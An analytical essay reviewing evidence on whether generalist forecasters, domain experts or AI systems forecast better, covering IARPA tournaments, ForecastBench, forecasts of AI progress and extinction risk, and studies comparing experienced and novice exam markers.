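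The analysts' forecasts got no such treatment. Goldstein and colleagues had also chosen the project's best method after seeing how about twenty performed, though they replied that several others were within 2% of it. A fairer test compares the analysts' market with the project's own prediction market. In that comparison, the volunteers had an advantage of about 10%, which was not statistically significant, according to *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin's follow-up for the think tank Institute for Progress. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Depending on how their forecasts were combined, the same volunteers did much better than the analysts, slightly better, or worse.

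Tetlock's account fits this. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, he says that the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30%, and that superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin. If both markets were that far behind, they were probably about equally good.

The claim is also wrong to credit superforecasters alone, because the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers along with a few dozen superforecasters. In a 2017 paper, the project's own researchers described the result as a win for superforecasters, and Leech and Yagudin at first repeated this. After a commenter objected, they asked Good Judgment, which confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

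It also isn't clear whether they were competing against domain experts. Analysts in the market could choose their questions, and many specialise narrowly. As one commenter on the 2022 review pointed out, an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Despite having a credential and a security clearance, that analyst would not be a domain expert on the question.

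The market may also have been a poor stand-in for what analysts do at work, which is write reports. One study found the market more accurate than the reports, but the reports rarely gave probabilities, so five other analysts had to read them and infer some. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the finding. The readers whose own forecasts were accurate also inferred accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, so the study may largely have measured the readers. (With only five of them, even that correlation is shaky.)

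### What is left of the forecasters' advantage

Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that practised forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found surprisingly little evidence on how forecasters compare with experts. In many of the studies, the experts had aims other than accuracy or were too few to make a good group forecast. In 2023 they concluded that top forecasters have a small average advantage over experts in the fields that researchers have studied, such as politics. They also saw "good reason to suspect" an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability. That seems too strong, because the 10% advantage in the fair comparison might have been due to chance.

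The better case for using forecasters is practical. Forecasters have public track records, so a government can find the best ones, whereas it usually has to choose experts by their degrees and posts. It may then have to choose between an excellent forecaster and an average expert, and the forecaster could be the better choice even if experts knew more on the whole. This argument depends on the difference in track records, though, and would lose its force if experts were willing to have their own forecasts scored. Existing studies provide little evidence on how the best forecasters compare with the best experts.

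Warren Hatch, the head of Good Judgment, replied to the 2022 review that most of the studies in it did not include superforecasters, and that the aim should be to combine superforecasters with experts. He is right about the studies, so they can't show whether superforecasters beat experts. Good Judgment's own benchmark, *Superforecasters* (2021), can't show this either, because it compares superforecasters on 108 questions with users of the company's public forecasting site, who are not domain experts.

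Some evidence supports combining the two skills. The forecasting company Hypermind tracked experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both on 217 questions about infectious disease. People who were both did best, and the experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average of the experts. Leech and Yagudin take these figures from a talk, so few details are available. They also note that the experts had all volunteered to forecast, so a typical epidemiologist might have done worse. But a 3% gap is small, and a health agency with a few epidemiologists on staff would probably gain more by teaching them to forecast than by replacing them.

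During the COVID-19 pandemic, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did better than a panel of experts at predicting how many cases and deaths the US would have by certain dates. One anonymous user also gave one of the earliest warnings about the virus, when many public health experts were playing it down. I would not read much into the warning, since a platform with thousands of users will often have somebody who was right early.

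Metaculus users are members of the public, but they forecast as a hobby and get a score for each forecast, so a win for them doesn't show that lay people in general would win. They could also read what epidemiologists were publishing and adjust for it, and in that sense the platform's forecast already contained a good deal of expert knowledge.

Generalists do worse when the important facts are secret. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Metaculus users took until mid-February to put it above 50%. On February 18, days before the battle of Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. This is one episode, but it is what one would expect if US intelligence did better because it had better information rather than better judgement.

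### AI systems catch up in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. That July, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

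Half of the test consists of "dataset questions", which a computer generates from records such as share prices and conflict data. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. The other half consists of "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms and are more often about one-off events. Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters' median on those as well.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in this comparison had made their forecasts in July 2024. To compare them with newer systems, the Forecasting Research Institute must estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Teamwork and updating contributed much of superforecasters' accuracy in the original project, so the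 2024 figure probably understates what they can do.

The test also favours the humans by scoring the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts, as a commenter pointed out under Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. A model forecasting alone lacks this advantage, although systems like Cassi's now do their own averaging.

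Another problem with market questions is that forecasters can copy the market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Copying is a good strategy, since *The copier line* analyzed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 scored worse than the price they had seen and none demonstrably beat it. Two forecasters who both stay close to the market will look equally skilled, regardless of what else they know.

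Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues that they can beat the market, citing the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting. The superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% probability, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's, so it would take many such meetings to establish an advantage.

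Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by recruiting ten professional forecasters for each of its FutureEval contests. They answer the same questions as AI "bots", which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Spring Results*, by Metaculus, gives −20.03 for the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 for spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the summer, when the professionals' lead was far too small to distinguish from luck.

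Individual professionals are also losing ground. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Good Judgment's post cites Metaculus for the claim that professionals win "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but no longer is. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written that such systems couldn't compete with the best people.

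Language models can match the best humans on these questions without having worked in diplomacy or finance. This suggests that forecasting at that level doesn't require what experts know from experience and have never written down. It doesn't show that specialist knowledge is unnecessary, because language models have read a great deal of what specialists have written, so they are not generalists in the sense used here. A person who can search well, find a base rate and stay consistent may need little else.

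Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may offer a direct comparison with experts, since it presents forecasts from political experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies side by side. However, it has expert forecasts for only six main events, and the groups made their forecasts on different dates, so those who went later had more news to go on.

### Questions that tournaments leave out

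A tournament needs questions that will have a clear public answer soon enough to hold people's interest. Most of the questions in IARPA's tournament resolved within a year, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty. Even a long record of success at forecasting three months ahead doesn't show that experts or generalists can forecast over those longer periods.

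Forecasts of rare disasters are just as hard to test. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 1%. A government that relied on this estimate, which is ten times too high, might overspend heavily on preparing for the event. Yet the error adds only about 0.00008 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. A tournament would need an enormous number of such questions to tell the two estimates apart, so superforecasters' records provide almost no evidence of how well they estimate tiny probabilities.

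Another gap in forecasting tournaments is conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, an example from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Only one election outcome will happen, so nobody can observe how the market would have behaved under the other. Policymakers often ask such questions, and an economist's understanding of causes might help more with them than it does in a tournament.

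Tournaments give no points for explanation, but officials may want that instead of a probability. Dominic Cummings, who advised the British prime minister early in the pandemic, said that some of the most useful material he received and circulated explained what was going on rather than forecasting what would happen. Michael Story, a superforecaster quoted by IFP, relayed the remark and added that people worried about a new disease want to know how it is likely to spread and what they can do about it.

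Forecasting tournaments use questions that an educated outsider can understand. Anyone can look up what the Federal Reserve does and how often it has cut rates. In research mathematics, as Leech and Yagudin concede, people without deep technical knowledge mostly wouldn't understand the question, and practice at forecasting wouldn't help them much.

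## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Questions about AI progress fall somewhere between questions about interest rates and research mathematics in how much specialist knowledge they require. Many concern *benchmarks*, standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. Anyone can look up past scores and extend the trend, but judging whether the trend will continue may take some knowledge of how companies build the models. Since 2021, several research projects have put the same AI questions to specialists and superforecasters. Both groups mostly underestimated progress, and superforecasters usually expected less of it than specialists did.

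### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, held this tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 and forecast many nearer events.

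The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the tournament's four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Everyone first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts. People could revise their forecasts at every stage.

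By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

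On AI, however, the experts did noticeably better. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
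| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised too, but less so. They had given the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that superforecasters had.

The two groups could still tie overall because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. The institute measured accuracy in standard deviations, but a rough calculation with Brier scores, where lower is better, shows the effect. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84, a gap of about 0.12. If the experts had led by that much on all four AI questions and tied on the rest, their average score would have been only about 0.013 better.

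The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

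Neither superforecasters nor experts, forecasting individually, beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, so rules that never predicted surprises did well. The "no change" rule must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks and made up for it on the other questions.

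Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which suggests that much of their individual error was noise. The median did not beat the trend, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule. It could not have helped much on AI, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction and taking a median does not remove a shared bias.

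An earlier experiment had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the superforecasters, who worked through the company Hypermind, underestimated it most. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt himself and the users of Metaculus made the best-calibrated forecasts. The Metaculus result is some evidence against the view that the superforecasters erred because they were generalists, since Metaculus is open to everyone. However, its users choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast AI probably already followed the field.

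### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The experts in the 2022 tournament were people willing to spend months on an unusual project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of better-known experts that the institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions in monthly surveys. For most quantities, people give a median forecast and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

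Experts generally expected faster progress than the public. The median expert thought AI would help with 18% of US work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters were much closer to the experts and only slightly more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median forecasts for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 were 92 gigawatts from experts, 86 from superforecasters and 83 from the public. The difference between experts and superforecasters was not significant. The public expected the fastest change on the question of when three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth $10 billion. Their forecast was 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

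The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A company that hires one eminent expert could therefore get a forecast far from the median.

Several forecasts have already turned out too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored a number of them in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table combines Todd's figures with the panel's published medians.

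| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts 75% and public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most panellists about 3 hours, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
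| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists 4%, by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion, by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result is the most striking, because AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 about five years early. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems and 33% is five, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was off by three problems. The experts were still wrong, but the percentages make the test look more precise than it was.

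Todd has a stake in the conclusion. In March 2025 he published an argument that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He joined the panel that August, so he was also assessing his own forecasts. He does report his misses. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts but still far too low. Of his five formal forecasts, three had outcomes within the range he gave, and in the other two progress was much faster than he predicted.

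Scoring forecasts early creates a more serious problem. A benchmark record can only rise, so a forecast can be proven too low before its deadline but can't be proven too high until the deadline passes. If the record reaches 60% in July, a forecast of 50% for the end of 2026 was too low, while a forecast of 90% could still come true. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 is probably too high, but in October the year still had more than two months to run. This bias can't explain the size of the misses on FrontierMath or programming, though it does make forecasters' overall record look more one-sided than it may turn out to be.

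Todd also notes that most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and so far they have been right. The errors were in forecasts of AI's capabilities and revenue.

### Mathematics

AI specialists' forecasts were less accurate for mathematics than for almost anything else. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in the field. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

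Less than two years before OpenAI's announcement, the researchers made a forecast whose median date was 28 years after it. The panel's experts did better in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but their question also counted AI that substantially helped a person solve one. A quarter of them put the chance below 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He assumed that finding something new would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

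All of these people knew something about AI. Some of the researchers may have known too little about mathematics to predict which of its problems AI would solve first, but on this question at least, long training in AI did not produce a good forecast.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

People with less impressive credentials have sometimes done much better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed their forecasts a year later. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

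| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

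These are good forecasts, considering how much the scores changed. On FrontierMath, the survey's respondents as a group were almost exactly right about the end of 2025, whereas Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. This comparison makes the respondents look somewhat better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24% while the survey was open, and some of them had already seen most of the jump. But the panellists answered months later, so they could have known about o3 too.

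The same people were much worse at predicting events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Following AI closely seems to help people predict test scores, but predicting revenue and public opinion also takes some knowledge of customers and voters.

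Most of these respondents had some background in AI, so they weren't generalists, but they also weren't the eminent specialists governments usually consult. Their success suggests that having recently followed the subject in detail matters more than seniority, and a generalist could do that within months. Nobody appears to have tested this by paying superforecasters to follow AI full-time for half a year and then comparing their forecasts with researchers'.

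### Why superforecasters expected less progress

One explanation is that superforecasters trust base rates and the status quo too much. Relying on comparison classes was associated with better accuracy in the geopolitical tournaments, where most events that might happen within a few months do not happen, but it is a handicap when a quantity is growing fast and has no good precedent. The climate forecasts fit this explanation, because superforecasters expected less change there too and were more accurate. They still overestimated carbon capture about thirtyfold, so they were not assuming that nothing would change.

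The superforecasters' caution about AI may have more to do with the particular people or their experience of geopolitics than with forecasting skill in general. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress. If good general forecasting habits made people too cautious about AI, the accurate forecasters should have expected less progress than the others.

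Some of the worst errors came from people who extrapolated too little. Epoch AI read the explanations for the low forecasts on Cybench and found that many respondents had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of following the trend. Todd made two other mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old rate and the new one in case the faster rate didn't last. He also misjudged the scale. When AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it can look no bigger than a rise from 10% to 12%. Someone who makes this mistake will assume that a benchmark is far from solved when AI scores 4% on it. A short lesson could correct this mistake, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both errors.

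Another possibility is that superforecasters knew too little about AI. In Steinhardt's experiment, the researchers learned from their first-year errors and superforecasters did not, perhaps because the researchers understood why they had been wrong. But if knowledge of AI were decisive, computer scientists' forecasts on the expert panel should differ from economists', and Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between types of expert. They compared only what people predicted, which doesn't show who will be right. Lack of effort is an unlikely cause, at least on the panel, where 47% of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'.

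The 2022 tournament put superforecasters and experts on the same teams, which should have spread the experts' knowledge. Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* give some reasons why it might not have. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow, and often waited more than a week for a reply. Another wished there had been calls to discuss disagreements in depth. Karger says that the institute didn't collect enough early forecasts on the short-run questions to check whether the groups moved closer together. The tournament therefore can't show whether superforecasters would have forecast AI better with a proper briefing.

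The experts may also have done better because of who joined the group and who stayed. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that community expect rapid and dangerous progress in AI. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% against 19%. If those who remained already tended to expect fast progress, they would have forecast well in any period when AI advanced quickly, whether or not they understood it better. They were also too optimistic about climate technology, which would fit a general tendency to expect rapid change.

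The later panel provides a partial test of this, because the institute sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would consult. Those experts differed little from superforecasters. This could mean that the larger gap in 2022 came from an unusual set of experts, but by the time of the later panel superforecasters had also seen three years of ChatGPT and its successors and could have revised their views. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. This counts against the idea that optimists just got lucky.

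Finally, four benchmarks are very few, and they are closely related. If developers find a better way to train language models, scores on mathematics, reading and general knowledge tend to rise together. As with judges whose errors are correlated, the extra questions then add little information. Four questions with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Experts beat superforecasters on all four benchmarks, but this is closer to one independent win than to four.

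The pattern appeared in Steinhardt's experiment, in the 2022 tournament and, more faintly, on the expert panel, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But all of that evidence comes from a single boom. It is a fairly good reason to adjust superforecasters' AI forecasts upwards while the boom lasts, and a somewhat weaker reason to adjust the experts' forecasts upwards too. It doesn't show which group would notice sooner if progress slowed.

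### The disagreement about extinction

AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed far more about AI's long-run dangers than about its progress. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The figures were 12% and 2% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. This suggests that experts don't exaggerate all small probabilities, a possibility Karger had considered, because they would then have given higher estimates for every danger. People can use millions of years of evidence to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but no such record exists for AI.

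The groups were also closer on when AI would become powerful than on what effects it would have. Experts expected a broadly capable AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters seem to have thought that regulation and slow adoption would reduce AI's effects.

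Once the 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Most of the questions were not about AI, so the test could have missed a link between accuracy on AI and views on its risks. In 2024, before most outcomes were known, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. If the two groups predict the same things for the next few years, outcomes in those years can't show which group is right.

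In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the topic and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but they barely changed their estimates. They then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

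Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

The extinction figures may also depend partly on how the institute asked for them. A reader commenting on the tournament's announcement noted that when the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates about a millionfold. An institute employee replied that this probably affected superforecasters and experts less, since they are more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be far larger than the eightfold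 gap between the two groups.

Neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' knowledge is a strong reason to give one group's estimate more weight, though people have cited both. The superforecasters, who gave the low estimate, earned their record on events a few months away, most of which were neither very likely nor very unlikely. Many of the experts, who gave the high estimate, chose to work on these dangers because they were already worried. Another reader pointed out that not all good forecasters give low numbers. He cited Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record that put the risk higher than the average superforecaster did, but acknowledged that he had only a handful of examples. Karger adds that the truth may lie outside the range between the two estimates.

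More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts will have been much less wrong if he has said so, while superforecasters will have the better Brier score by only 0.008 if he hasn't.

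## Expert and non-expert judges compared on tasks outside AI

Rating a finished piece of work is easier to study than forecasting, because researchers can have two groups judge the same item and compare them without waiting years for an outcome. Exam boards, search-engine researchers and political scientists have all compared experts with cheaper non-expert judges, often because experts were scarce. Most used an expert's verdict as the reference standard.

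### Exam marking

Exam boards in England mostly hire schoolteachers to mark GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. In the 2000s, they ran short of experienced markers in some subjects. In *The ‘Marking Expertise’ projects*, Suto and Nádas tested whether maths and physics graduates who had never taught or marked could do the job. Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009) later reanalysed the results in *Thinking about making the right mark* to see what training had contributed.

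For each subject, six experienced examiners and six graduates marked 15 pupils' answers to every question. The principal examiner, who leads the marking, then went through the questions with them one by one in a meeting that lasted five or six hours. Afterwards they marked another 50 answers to each question. The table shows how often they gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner. A question counted as simple if the marker only had to match the answer to the mark scheme or scan it for something short, such as a number, and as complex if the marker also had to evaluate or scrutinise the answer.

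| Markers | Simple, before meeting | Simple, after | Complex, before meeting | Complex, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths examiners | 95% | 93% | 88% | 87% |
| Maths graduates | 92% | 91% | 79% | 87% |
| Physics examiners | 100% | 99% | 76% | 79% |
| Physics graduates | 96% | 99% | 67% | 77% |

Before the meeting, the graduates were nine points behind on complex questions in both subjects. Afterwards they were two points behind in physics and level in maths. When Suto and Nádas compared the groups question by question, they found significant differences on only one of the 20 maths questions and two of the 13 physics questions, and all three differences were small. Even if the groups were equally good, 33 such tests would produce one or two significant differences by chance.

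With six markers in each group, the study could have missed a modest gap. It also had no group that skipped the meeting, so some of the graduates' improvement may have come from practice.

The graduates could catch up in a day partly because examiners had already put much of their expertise into the mark scheme. One physics scheme, printed in the same journal issue as the reanalysis, is for a question about the energy three lamps use in 12 hours. It gives the working and the answer, 0.65 kilowatt hours, and lists wrong answers that still earn some credit. One is 648, which a pupil would get by forgetting to convert watts to kilowatts. A marker with this list doesn't have to work out where the pupil went wrong.

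These graduates were not generalists, though. Someone with a physics degree knows all the physics in an exam for 16-year-olds and lacks only experience of teaching and marking it. So the study shows that this experience added little for people who already knew the subject.

Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, compared markers with different levels of expertise. Five groups of seven to nine people marked answers to 23 questions from an international GCSE in biology, after practising on at least 15 answers to each question. Experienced examiners gave the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time, biology teachers 92%, biology graduates 89%, graduates in other subjects 88% and people who had not been to university 87%. With a mark scheme and some practice, biology graduates matched the principal examiner only about one percentage point more often than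 graduates in other subjects.

The differences look small partly because everyone marked the 13 simple questions almost perfectly. If all the disagreements were on the ten complex questions, the examiners disagreed with the principal examiner on about 14% of those answers and the non-graduates on about 30%.

Suto and Nádas concluded that general education predicted accuracy better than biology education, teaching experience or marking experience. They suggest that the main skill is interpreting a mark scheme as its author intended, which any graduate may be able to do. The averages don't obviously support their conclusion, since examiners were five points ahead of biology graduates, while graduates in other subjects were only one point ahead of non-graduates. Their explanation is that the examiners also tended to be better educated, but with groups this small it is hard to separate the effects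 of education and experience.

### Marking essays

English is a harder test of whether non-experts can replace experts, because nobody can list every good essay in advance. Royal-Dawson and Baird, in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, had 57 people mark the work of the same 98 pupils on a national English test for 14-year-olds. All had English degrees. Some had never taught, some were trainee teachers, some had taught for at least three years, and nine had marked the test before. Everyone had two days of training and received feedback on a sample of their marking.

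Across the whole test, the average correlation with the chief marker's scores ranged from 0.89 for graduates who had never taught to 0.92 for experienced markers. The groups did not differ significantly on the short reading questions or the main writing task, but they did on the two tasks about Shakespeare. On the Shakespeare reading task, the average correlation was 0.78 for the graduates and 0.86 for the experienced markers. On the Shakespeare writing task, it was 0.74 for the graduates and 0.80 for the experienced markers.

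The graduates may have lacked a sense of how 14-year-olds write about Shakespeare, which is hard to put into a mark scheme. They had studied English at university, so ignorance of Shakespeare is an unlikely explanation. Trainee teachers, who had spent a little time in classrooms, scored between the graduates and the qualified teachers on both tasks.

The graduates also varied more. On the Shakespeare writing task, the least reliable graduate had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the least reliable experienced marker, but the best graduate was almost as good as the best experienced marker. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) found something similar with 359 markers of GCSE English. Examiners, trainee teachers, English undergraduates and undergraduates from other subjects were equally accurate overall. The examiners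 were more consistent than the undergraduates, but some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

An exam board that hires graduates therefore needs a way to find the good ones. According to Royal-Dawson and Baird, people who applied to mark a test used in ranking university applicants in Queensland, Australia, did not have to show any subject knowledge, but they needed experience of marking against criteria and had to do well on trial tasks. Accuracy on simple questions is another possible screen, since Suto and Nádas found that physics markers who were accurate on those also tended to be accurate on complex ones. Confidence would be a poor screen, because the more confident physics graduates were less accurate, although the opposite was true of physics examiners. With six people in each group, neither pattern is secure.

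Choosing which questions to give these markers is also difficult. Meadows and Billington found that some questions were harder for particular groups to mark reliably, but obvious features, such as the number of marks available, did not predict which questions these were. An exam board would have to test each type of question with each type of marker.

Good markers also disagree a lot about essays. In Royal-Dawson and Baird's study, markers of all backgrounds gave a pupil the same overall level as the chief marker did only 61% of the time. With agreement that low, the chief marker's own judgement is open to question, and a graduate who disagrees isn't necessarily wrong.

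### Many junior markers against one senior marker

Benton's *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?* (2019) avoids this problem by testing how well marks predict a pupil's results in other exams, which the senior examiner doesn't control. Exam boards monitor their markers by mixing in *seed scripts*, which senior examiners have already marked. Many junior examiners mark the same seed scripts without knowing the official mark. Benton used 10,786 seed scripts from 724 exam papers to compare the predictions from the official mark with those from the average of the junior examiners' marks.

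The average correlated slightly better with the pupils' other results than the official mark did, with mean correlations of 0.778 and 0.761. In science and maths the two were nearly equal (0.793 and 0.788). The gap was wider (0.771 and 0.744) in subjects such as the humanities, where marking takes more judgement and individual markers differ more. The averaging formula predicts this wider gap, since there is more noise to remove.

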